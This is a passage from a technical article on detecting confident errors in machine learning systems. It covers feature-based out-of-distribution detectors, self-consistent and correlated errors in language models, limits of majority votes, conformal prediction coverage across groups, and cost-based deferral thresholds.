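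Any step at right angles to the gradient $\nabla_\phi s$ leaves the confidence unchanged to first order, just as a hiker on a slope can walk along a contour line without changing altitude. In 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are at right angles to the gradient.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the argument holds only for small steps and the gradient points in a different direction for each input. The argument also applies to any smooth score that reduces 768 numbers to one, including the score that Shin and Kim propose instead. We can use it to identify where extra information could be, but we need experiments to find out whether there is any.

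They found that much of the apparent extra information in the features was redundant. They built many detectors from the features, varying the directions, the distance measure, and whether they compared an image with all the training images or only with those of its predicted class. The last choice mattered most. Comparing within the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the detectors were used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they were combined with softmax confidence. The distances had mostly measured how clearly an image belonged to its class, which softmax confidence already measures.

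CANARY, the detector they built on this finding, uses what remains after the main directions of variation are removed. It needs no further training of the network and works in four steps.

1. Collect the features of all training images that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Subtract the average $\mu$ from the features of the new image and remove those directions. With $V$ holding the 512 directions, the remainder, or residual, is $r(x)=(I-VV^{\top})(\phi(x)-\mu)$. For ViT-B/16 it has 256 dimensions.
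2. Take the class that the network predicts, and measure the distance from the new residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training residuals of that class.
3. Compare this distance with those of correctly classified validation images. The score $s_r$ is the share of them that lie further out, so a low value marks an odd residual. Convert the softmax confidence to a percentile $s_m$ in a similar way, with high again meaning safe.
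4. Combine the two with a weight $w$ that gives the best ranking on ordinary validation images:

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

The best weight for ViT-B/16 was 0.95, which leaves the residual little influence. Suppose an image is at the 60th percentile for softmax confidence. If its residual is more unusual than those of 99% of the validation images, instead of average, its score falls as much as if its softmax percentile had dropped from 60 to 49. For EfficientNet-B4, which had the lowest weight (0.70), the same residual lowers the score as much as a drop from 60 to 11.

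Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images each, which gives 385 settings. Most were standard photographs with added noise, blur or similar damage. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the lowest area possible at the network's accuracy. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 settings. By AUROC the count was 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were also small:

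| Network | Average AUROC, softmax | Average AUROC, CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0088 means that out of 10,000 pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, CANARY puts 88 more in the correct order. For ViT-B/16, the network with the 767 ignored directions, CANARY puts 8 more in the correct order. The largest gain Shin and Kim report for any group of images is 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

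The gains tend to be larger where softmax confidence ranks errors badly. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the better softmax ranking gained 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.42. A team could therefore use ordinary validation data to predict whether the method is worth adding. It takes almost no compute to run, so even a small gain may justify it.

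CANARY would probably not have caught the dogs. Shin and Kim state that it can't detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class, because such an input leaves no unusual residual. They also tested it on errors among known classes, whereas the network had no class for the dogs.

### Networks that preserve distance

One remedy for feature collapse is to make the network keep different inputs apart. A bi-Lipschitz constraint does this by requiring, for any two inputs,

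$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\le d\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr)\le K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

where $f$ now stands for the features. The lower bound prevents collapse. In the two-coordinate example, (3, 0) and (3, 100) are 100 apart, so with $K_L=0.5$ their features must be at least 50 apart. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. In practice, researchers approximate the constraint with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances.

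van Amersfoort and colleagues applied the constraint to two methods that place a distance-based classifier on top of a network. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested whether uncertainty could pick out photographs of house numbers. AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one method and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network designs, though, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit.

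Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, used a simpler version. They trained an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, then measured how dense the training data was around a new input's features. On house numbers, this method's AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.944 for the softmax entropy of a standard network and 0.977 for an ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100, which looks much more like CIFAR-10, it was 0.913, compared with 0.894 for softmax entropy and 0.921 for the ensemble. A single network can thus roughly match an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but it improves less on softmax entropy when the new images resemble the old ones.

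That limit makes sense because the constraint preserves distances between inputs, and pixel distance is a poor measure of how much the content of two images differs. A photograph of a dog may be as close, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of a cat as two photographs of cats are to each other, so preserving those distances doesn't force the network to learn the difference between dogs and cats.

The problem is worst when all images come from one narrow domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a detector that uses the features of a separate teacher network. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images of new classes from the same domain.

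Training a network to pack each class more tightly might make collapse worse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that adding a penalty for loosely packed classes improved classification but lowered the detector's average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This evidence is weak because part of the detector had been trained on images of house numbers, which were also one of the three test sets.

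### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Another approach is to train the network to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with random noise images, including noise adjusted to make the network as confident as possible. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, and AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, confidence stayed at 76% and AUROC barely changed. The theorem still applied, so the network still became overconfident when noise was scaled up enough, but the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

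Outlier exposure uses real data in place of noise. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that developers can rarely find examples that fully represent the inputs a system will receive in use, so they substitute a large and varied collection. When Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones, which a useful classifier should still get right. A team that adopts outlier exposure may therefore get fewer undetected errors on new classes but more errors on known ones.

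Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Larger models and more data

Larger models trained on more varied images have richer features, and Li and colleagues agree that this helps. With softmax confidence and the same 95% threshold, a standard ResNet-50 let through 77% of the images in one difficult collection of new classes, and a very large network pretrained on internet images let through 56%. But the irreducible error fell slowly with size and was still above 5% for the largest network. Some of the best results came from models whose pretraining data had included the supposedly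 new classes, so the test did not measure how those models handle unfamiliar inputs.

More data of the familiar kind can even make ensembles and other Bayesian methods less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as familiar data accumulates, but the data still leaves out just as many things. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks in which only the last layer was Bayesian. As they added training data, the classifier got worse at detecting new classes, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

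### Whether these methods answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that all these remedies share a deeper fault, because they answer a different question from the one that matters. To decide whether an input is from a new distribution, we need to compare how likely it is under the new distribution and under the old one:

$$p(\text{new}\mid x)\ \text{rises with}\ \frac{p(x\mid\text{new})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

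A detector that has seen only familiar data can at best estimate the denominator, which is how likely an input is under the familiar data. A better model of the familiar data can therefore be a worse detector. In the paper's example, familiar and new inputs follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although new inputs are much more common near 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left gives larger numbers a higher anomaly score and reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC for this example.

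The argument holds for detectors meant to work on every kind of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show that they fail on any particular kind. For example, house numbers are easy to detect as unfamiliar when a network was trained on animals and vehicles. Detection can also work well outside image classification. *AP-OOD* reports an average AUROC of 0.964 for detecting unfamiliar texts given to a summarization model, without any examples of them in training. Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included a trained class among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

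The argument does establish that a developer needs some source of information about the unfamiliar inputs. Getting that information is feasible if the inputs share a common structure and someone can collect representative examples, as with the bottles and cans. Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for self-driving cars, where unfamiliar situations are certain to occur but differ each time.

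## Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

A language model can be confidently wrong even when nothing in the question is unfamiliar. Asking it again reveals the error only if its answer changes. Asking a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often fail on the same questions.

### Uncertainty from token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step $t$ it computes a probability $p_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the token it chose. Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

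$$h_t=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats (using natural logarithms). If one token has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0.

A common score for a whole answer is the average of its token entropies, but an average can hide high uncertainty about one important word. If nine tokens in an answer have entropies near 0 and the tenth, a name, has an entropy of 2, the average is only about 0.2. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the average with the highest token entropy. Across eight question-answering datasets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, the combined score detected wrong answers about as well as methods that need several samples, with a fraction of the computation.

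Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" even though all three give the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used, removes the effect of wording. We sample several answers to the same question with some randomness, then put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually makes that judgement. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

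$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

The full version weights answers by their probabilities, but counting them is enough to see how it works. Suppose six of ten answers say that a treaty dates from 1848 and four say 1849:

$$SE=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4)\approx 0.67\text{ nats}$$

If a model gives ten answers with ten different meanings, their entropy is 2.30 nats. If all ten answers date a treaty to 1848 when it is from 1849, the entropy is 0. The entropy would also be 0 if all ten were right, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases.

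More samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all of ten samples about 60% of the time, and in all of twenty samples about 36% of the time. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, all ten samples will repeat it about 90% of the time.

### Errors that survive every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

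A larger model can therefore make fewer errors while sampling misses a larger share of them. Suppose a small model gets 250 of 1,000 questions wrong. On 200 of those its answer varies between samples, and on the other 50 it repeats the same wrong answer. If a larger model makes 50 errors of each kind, the total falls to 100, but the share that sampling can't reveal rises from 20% to 50%.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error, each mixed with correct answers, for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On varying errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, mostly worse than chance. This makes sense because a self-consistent error has entropy at or near zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so those correct answers look riskier. Token probability did slightly better on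 these errors, at 0.46 to 0.63.

Self-consistent errors are, by definition, those that repeated sampling can't catch, so these figures don't show how well sampling catches confident errors in general. In an audit of on-device language models, repeated sampling caught most confident errors.

### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

A language model may repeat a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the same model could answer correctly. They used two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and three checks.

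1. **Knowledge.** The model answers a question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling, after seeing three examples. It counts as knowing the answer if all six match the reference exactly. The models passed on about 66% of TriviaQA and 31% of Natural Questions.
2. **Error.** The model gets the same question after a different, harmless introduction, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The check looks for a wrong answer. Asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama-3.1-8B first answered "polar bear", then "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful.
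3. **Certainty.** The researchers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they choose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.

Across models, datasets and measures, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the certainty threshold. These percentages exclude errors on questions the model never got right. With realistic prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, and about 40% of those errors were confident by first-token probability. Confident errors therefore made up just under 4% of the questions it knew. The same calculation gives about 1% on TriviaQA.

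A model "knows" an answer here if it answers correctly six times under one prompt, which is a narrow test. To check it, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers but only 5% to 7% of the others, so the test does seem to pick out a real difference. On Natural Questions, the confident errors also overlapped between prompt types about two to five times as much as random sets of errors of the same size.

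The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, found a similar range of 10% to 40% with two other prompts. Both papers also tested a 27-billion-parameter model, which was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion one, or slightly more so, but is still far from the frontier. The 9% to 43% range shouldn't be applied to much stronger models, because the 2026 results on those models address a separate question, whether different models fail together.

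### Whether different models make different mistakes

Asking a second model may not catch an error that the first one repeats, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

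Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even two strangers would tend to pick them. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after the researchers accounted for those factors. As a result, a model used to grade others overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

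*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' training data may have included some of the outcomes.

Other results are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the leaderboard results, because Kim and colleagues counted only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, whereas the larger Llama model may have been right on many of Qwen's errors. The errors that Simhi and colleagues found models making despite knowing the answer were also mostly specific to one model, with overlaps of only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

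Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. They gave Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a second model and trained a probe, a small classifier, on that model's activations. On science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself separated self-consistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879. The larger model's probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain came from using its activations instead of Qwen2.5-7B's.

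A model from a different family may still make the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that pairing models from different families lowered error correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim.

### What a majority vote can and cannot gain

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

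The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so the weak models alone don't explain this result. Still, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and identifying the best model requires the answer key. A lawyer would probably have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel holds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, $k$ judges are worth

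$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times 0.391)=2.18$ votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task of choosing the more plausible of two explanations:

| Panel and task | Majority vote | Best single model |
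|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, nine judges, explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%). All nine were wrong on 51 items. We can infer that they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and were split between two wrong answers on the other 22. A rule that reviews every disagreement would catch the 22 but miss the 29. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed.

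A panel with only two effective votes can still outperform a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops and found about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The effective number measures how much of the panel is redundant, but whether the vote beats the best member also depends on how much better that member is than the rest.

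Any method that returns one of the models' own answers, such as a vote or a router that picks a model for each question, has a stricter limit. If all the models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of the questions, the method can be right on at most $1-\beta$. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured $\beta$ for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17, so $\beta$ was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. The estimate of $\beta$ is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

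Correlations between pairs of models don't determine $\beta$. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, a different model is wrong on each of the first three questions, and all three are wrong on the fourth. In another, a different pair is wrong on each of the first three, and all three models are right on the fourth. In both cases each model gets two questions wrong and each pair fails together once, but $\beta$ is 25% in the first case and 0 in the second. On the mathematics problems, $\beta$ was about 2.5 times the value that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Finding the ceiling therefore requires counting how often all the models fail together on questions with known answers.

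Getting near the ceiling is also hard. Chen tried four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models, and none clearly improved on always using the best one. Votes by three models of unequal quality were, on average, less accurate than the best of the three. When the models were of similar accuracy, a mixed group of three scored 2.7 percentage points higher than three samples from the best model on one benchmark, but the gain on mathematics was not statistically significant.

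Review can catch some errors despite the ceiling on accuracy. If every model is wrong but their answers differ, the vote fails, but the disagreement still sends the case to a person. Letting models discuss their answers can remove that warning. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates, such as how many objects of some kind exist. Three rounds of debate among copies of the same model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error on each question essentially unchanged. A threshold on the spread would have passed far more cases after the debate, although the answers were hardly better.

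Even without debate, averaging could remove little of the error, because about 91% of the variance in a model's error came from its average error on each question, which all its samples share. Teams of 30 copies lowered the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas samples with no shared error would have lowered it by 74% to 79%. Ensembles of networks have the same problem when their members share a bias. Mixing five models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made of one model each, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

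### Where the shared errors come from

Shared training text is the most common explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so many models can learn the same widespread misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests shared training text, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as possible causes in its forecasting models, but doesn't test them. Fortuna and Bertalanič say their correlations can't identify the cause, since difficult questions or mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. They flagged 5.5% of their questions because the answer key may be wrong, and removing these changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key are not the main source.

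An experiment that controlled the training text gives better evidence that such text can cause confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used synthetic data containing misleading associations. For example, if most people with a certain surname come from one country, a model may assign that country to everyone with the name. Stronger associations caused more errors, and the models made them with high confidence. The paper also proves that a simplified type of model will inevitably rely on such associations if it generalizes well. These results concern errors within one model, and don't show how much of the agreement between commercial models comes from text they share.

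Attractive wrong options contribute to these errors in multiple-choice tests. The Colombian models' 87% agreement on the wrong option is hard to explain otherwise, and they consistently missed questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a concrete option instead. Kohli's judges had a similar bias toward "contradiction", which made up 51% of the wrong labels on items that all nine got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of items overall. Some of the hardest legal questions were unfair because they were about a document that the models had not received.

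Answer options can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also fail together without them. Chen compared the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Options give each model some chance of guessing correctly, so with dozens of models, at least one is likely to be right. Although options make it easier for models to agree on a particular wrong answer, they also make it less likely that every model will be wrong.

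Models answer when they should abstain because training rewards guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict the next word pushes models towards plausible errors, and that common tests then reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

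A model that guesses may give a different answer each time. The preprint *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates. Their semantic entropy is 1.10 nats, so a rule that sends high-entropy answers for review would probably have caught them. Rewards for guessing are therefore a good explanation for wrong answers in general, but a weak one for wrong answers that repeat.

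The training that turns a base model into an assistant may turn its varied guesses into repeated ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, were mostly well calibrated when they answered directly. If 70% of their samples shared a meaning, that meaning was right about 70% of the time. Assistant training could break this calibration, and so could having the model write out its reasoning first. But writing out reasoning made base models underconfident, which would cause unnecessary reviews rather than missed errors.

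Simhi and colleagues found a matching change in Mistral-7B after instruction tuning. Among the base model's errors on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of such errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Tan and colleagues list misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes of self-consistent errors, but they don't settle the question.

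If later training causes part of the problem, developers could change what it rewards. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers during training and rewards the model for being right and for agreement that tracks correctness, so wrong answers earn no reward for being consistent. The method compares each answer with a reference, so it needs training questions with known answers.

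## Calibrated estimates that still miss critical cases

Even if such training worked perfectly, so that answers given at 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, a review rule based on that confidence could still miss critical cases. The 90% may be an average over easy and hard groups, it doesn't reflect how serious an error would be, and it may describe only the next step of a task when the outcome is what matters.

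### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a range or set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the correct one. The method assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the four steps of the split version.

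1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Predict the remaining $n$ cases and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, sort the errors from small to large, and take the one at rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus $\hat q$.

With 99 held-out cases and $\alpha$ at 10%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the truth. In general,

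$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the interval for input $X$ and $Y$ is the true value. This property is called marginal coverage. "Coverage" here means the share of cases whose interval contains the truth, whereas in selective prediction it means the share of cases that the system accepts. "Marginal" means that the probability is an average over all the cases that might arrive. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are wrong for every patient under 25, which the guarantee allows if the intervals cover more than 95% of older patients.

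Suppose a self-driving system's intervals contain the truth in 92.1% of daytime cases, which make up 95% of the total, but in only 50% of night-time cases:

$$0.95\times 92.1\% + 0.05\times 50\% \approx 90.0\%$$

The system meets its 90% coverage target. Out of 10,000 cases, about 1,000 have true values outside their intervals, including 250 of the 500 night cases. Anyone who checks only the overall coverage will find nothing wrong. If the system requests help only when an interval is wide, it will miss every night case where the interval is narrow and wrong.

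Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found a milder version of this problem in a camera system that detects vehicles and people. They used conformal risk control, a related method that limits an average loss, in this case the miss rate (the share of objects the detector overlooks). They set the limit at 20%, but a single confidence threshold for all kinds of bad weather gave a miss rate of 25.1% in fog. On a second dataset, a threshold chosen using data from clear days gave a miss rate of 28% to 36% at night.

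### What guarantees for groups can repair

The obvious fix is to calibrate each group separately. If we run the last three steps on night-time cases alone, the intervals for new night-time cases will also have 90% coverage. When Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold for each condition, the detector stayed within the 20% limit at night, but it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The method also requires knowing the current conditions, and Taylor and colleagues could not isolate fog when they tried to recognize the weather from camera images. No threshold could have guaranteed a much stricter limit, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects at every threshold.

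Separate calibration also needs enough cases in each group. With $n$ cases, the widest interval we can justify uses the largest error among them, and it covers a new case with probability only $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for four cases. Coverage of $1-\alpha$ needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ cases per group, which is 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 999 for 99.9%.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers for high-risk groups under two standard methods: a common calibration for everyone and a separate calibration for each group. Overall coverage was on target, but at least one method fell short in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. For patients with the most severe symptoms in one cohort, a common calibration aimed at 90% covered 82.5% of visits. Forecast errors were larger for these patients than for others,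 and more data on everyone wouldn't have fixed that. For patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, the common calibration reached its 95% target, but separate calibration covered only 57.8% of visits because there were so few patients to calibrate on. Combining the two methods, with extra pooling of data, raised this to 93.3%, but the intervals were about 1.6 times as wide as with a pooled common calibration.

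Protecting every group, including those nobody thought to list, would be safer, but it requires very wide intervals. Suppose we want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. One way is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%, because even if all the failures (0.5% of cases) fell in a single 5% group, that group would still have 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this with substantially narrower intervals without assumptions about the data. An exact guarantee for each individual case would generally require intervals of infinite average width.

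The method in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) can guarantee coverage in each group if someone lists the groups in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the resulting prediction sets were much larger than necessary.

Raising the confidence threshold may not help the hidden group either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more often. But on photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell, because the classifier was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident. On sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy less in the worst group (from 65% to 75%) than in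 the next worst (from 77% to 95%).

A pattern the classifier has learned to rely on doesn't hold in these groups. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It can then confidently miss fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. When Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group, abstaining improved accuracy in all the groups. That training requires group labels, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

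### When an error costs more than a review

Even an estimate that is right for every group isn't enough to decide whether to act on an output or send it for review, because the decision also depends on costs. The earlier rule, to review when the error probability $p$ exceeds $r/L$, follows from comparing the expected cost of acting on the output, $pL$, with the cost of deferring to a perfect reviewer, $r$.

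If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a deferral, a system should defer whenever its probability of error exceeds 0.1%. Even a system that is correctly 99.5% confident should therefore defer, because its 0.5% probability of error is five times that threshold. Acting on 1,000 such cases would cause five failures on average, which is as bad as 5,000 deferrals, while deferring all of them would mean only 1,000. A rule that reviews only outputs below 95% confidence would let every one of these cases through, even though the estimates are accurate.

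In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) traces this rule to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so a system needs a way to change it when the stakes change. A car might need a lower threshold beside a school than on an empty road.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and *UtilityBench* (2026) points to research that accounts for their performance. If the reviewer is wrong with probability $e$, deferring costs $r+eL$, and the system should defer when $p-e>r/L$. In the example above, if the reviewer gets 0.4% of cases wrong, deferring at 99.5% confidence has no benefit.

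Language models don't seem to abstain more by themselves when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. The models saw the penalty in the prompt, but as it rose to 100, neither their stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed much.

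The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. But every average was still below zero, so the models would have done better by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was far too high, and a rule based on penalties can't correct that. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did find that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested. Both results can be true if models abstain more when they are unsure but don't adjust for the penalty for an error.

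### Why small probabilities are hard to estimate

When the stakes are high, applying the cost rule requires distinguishing an error probability of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. Suppose engineers check 200 outputs that a model gave at 99.9% confidence. If the true error rate is 0.5%, they still have a 37% chance of finding no errors. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, they would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. They would need about 3,000 more for each group of cases that might have its own error rate, such as those at night or in fog.

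Common measures of calibration barely reflect large relative errors in a small predicted failure rate. A model with 99.9% confidence that is right 99.5% of the time is off by only 0.4 percentage points, but it fails five times as often as predicted.

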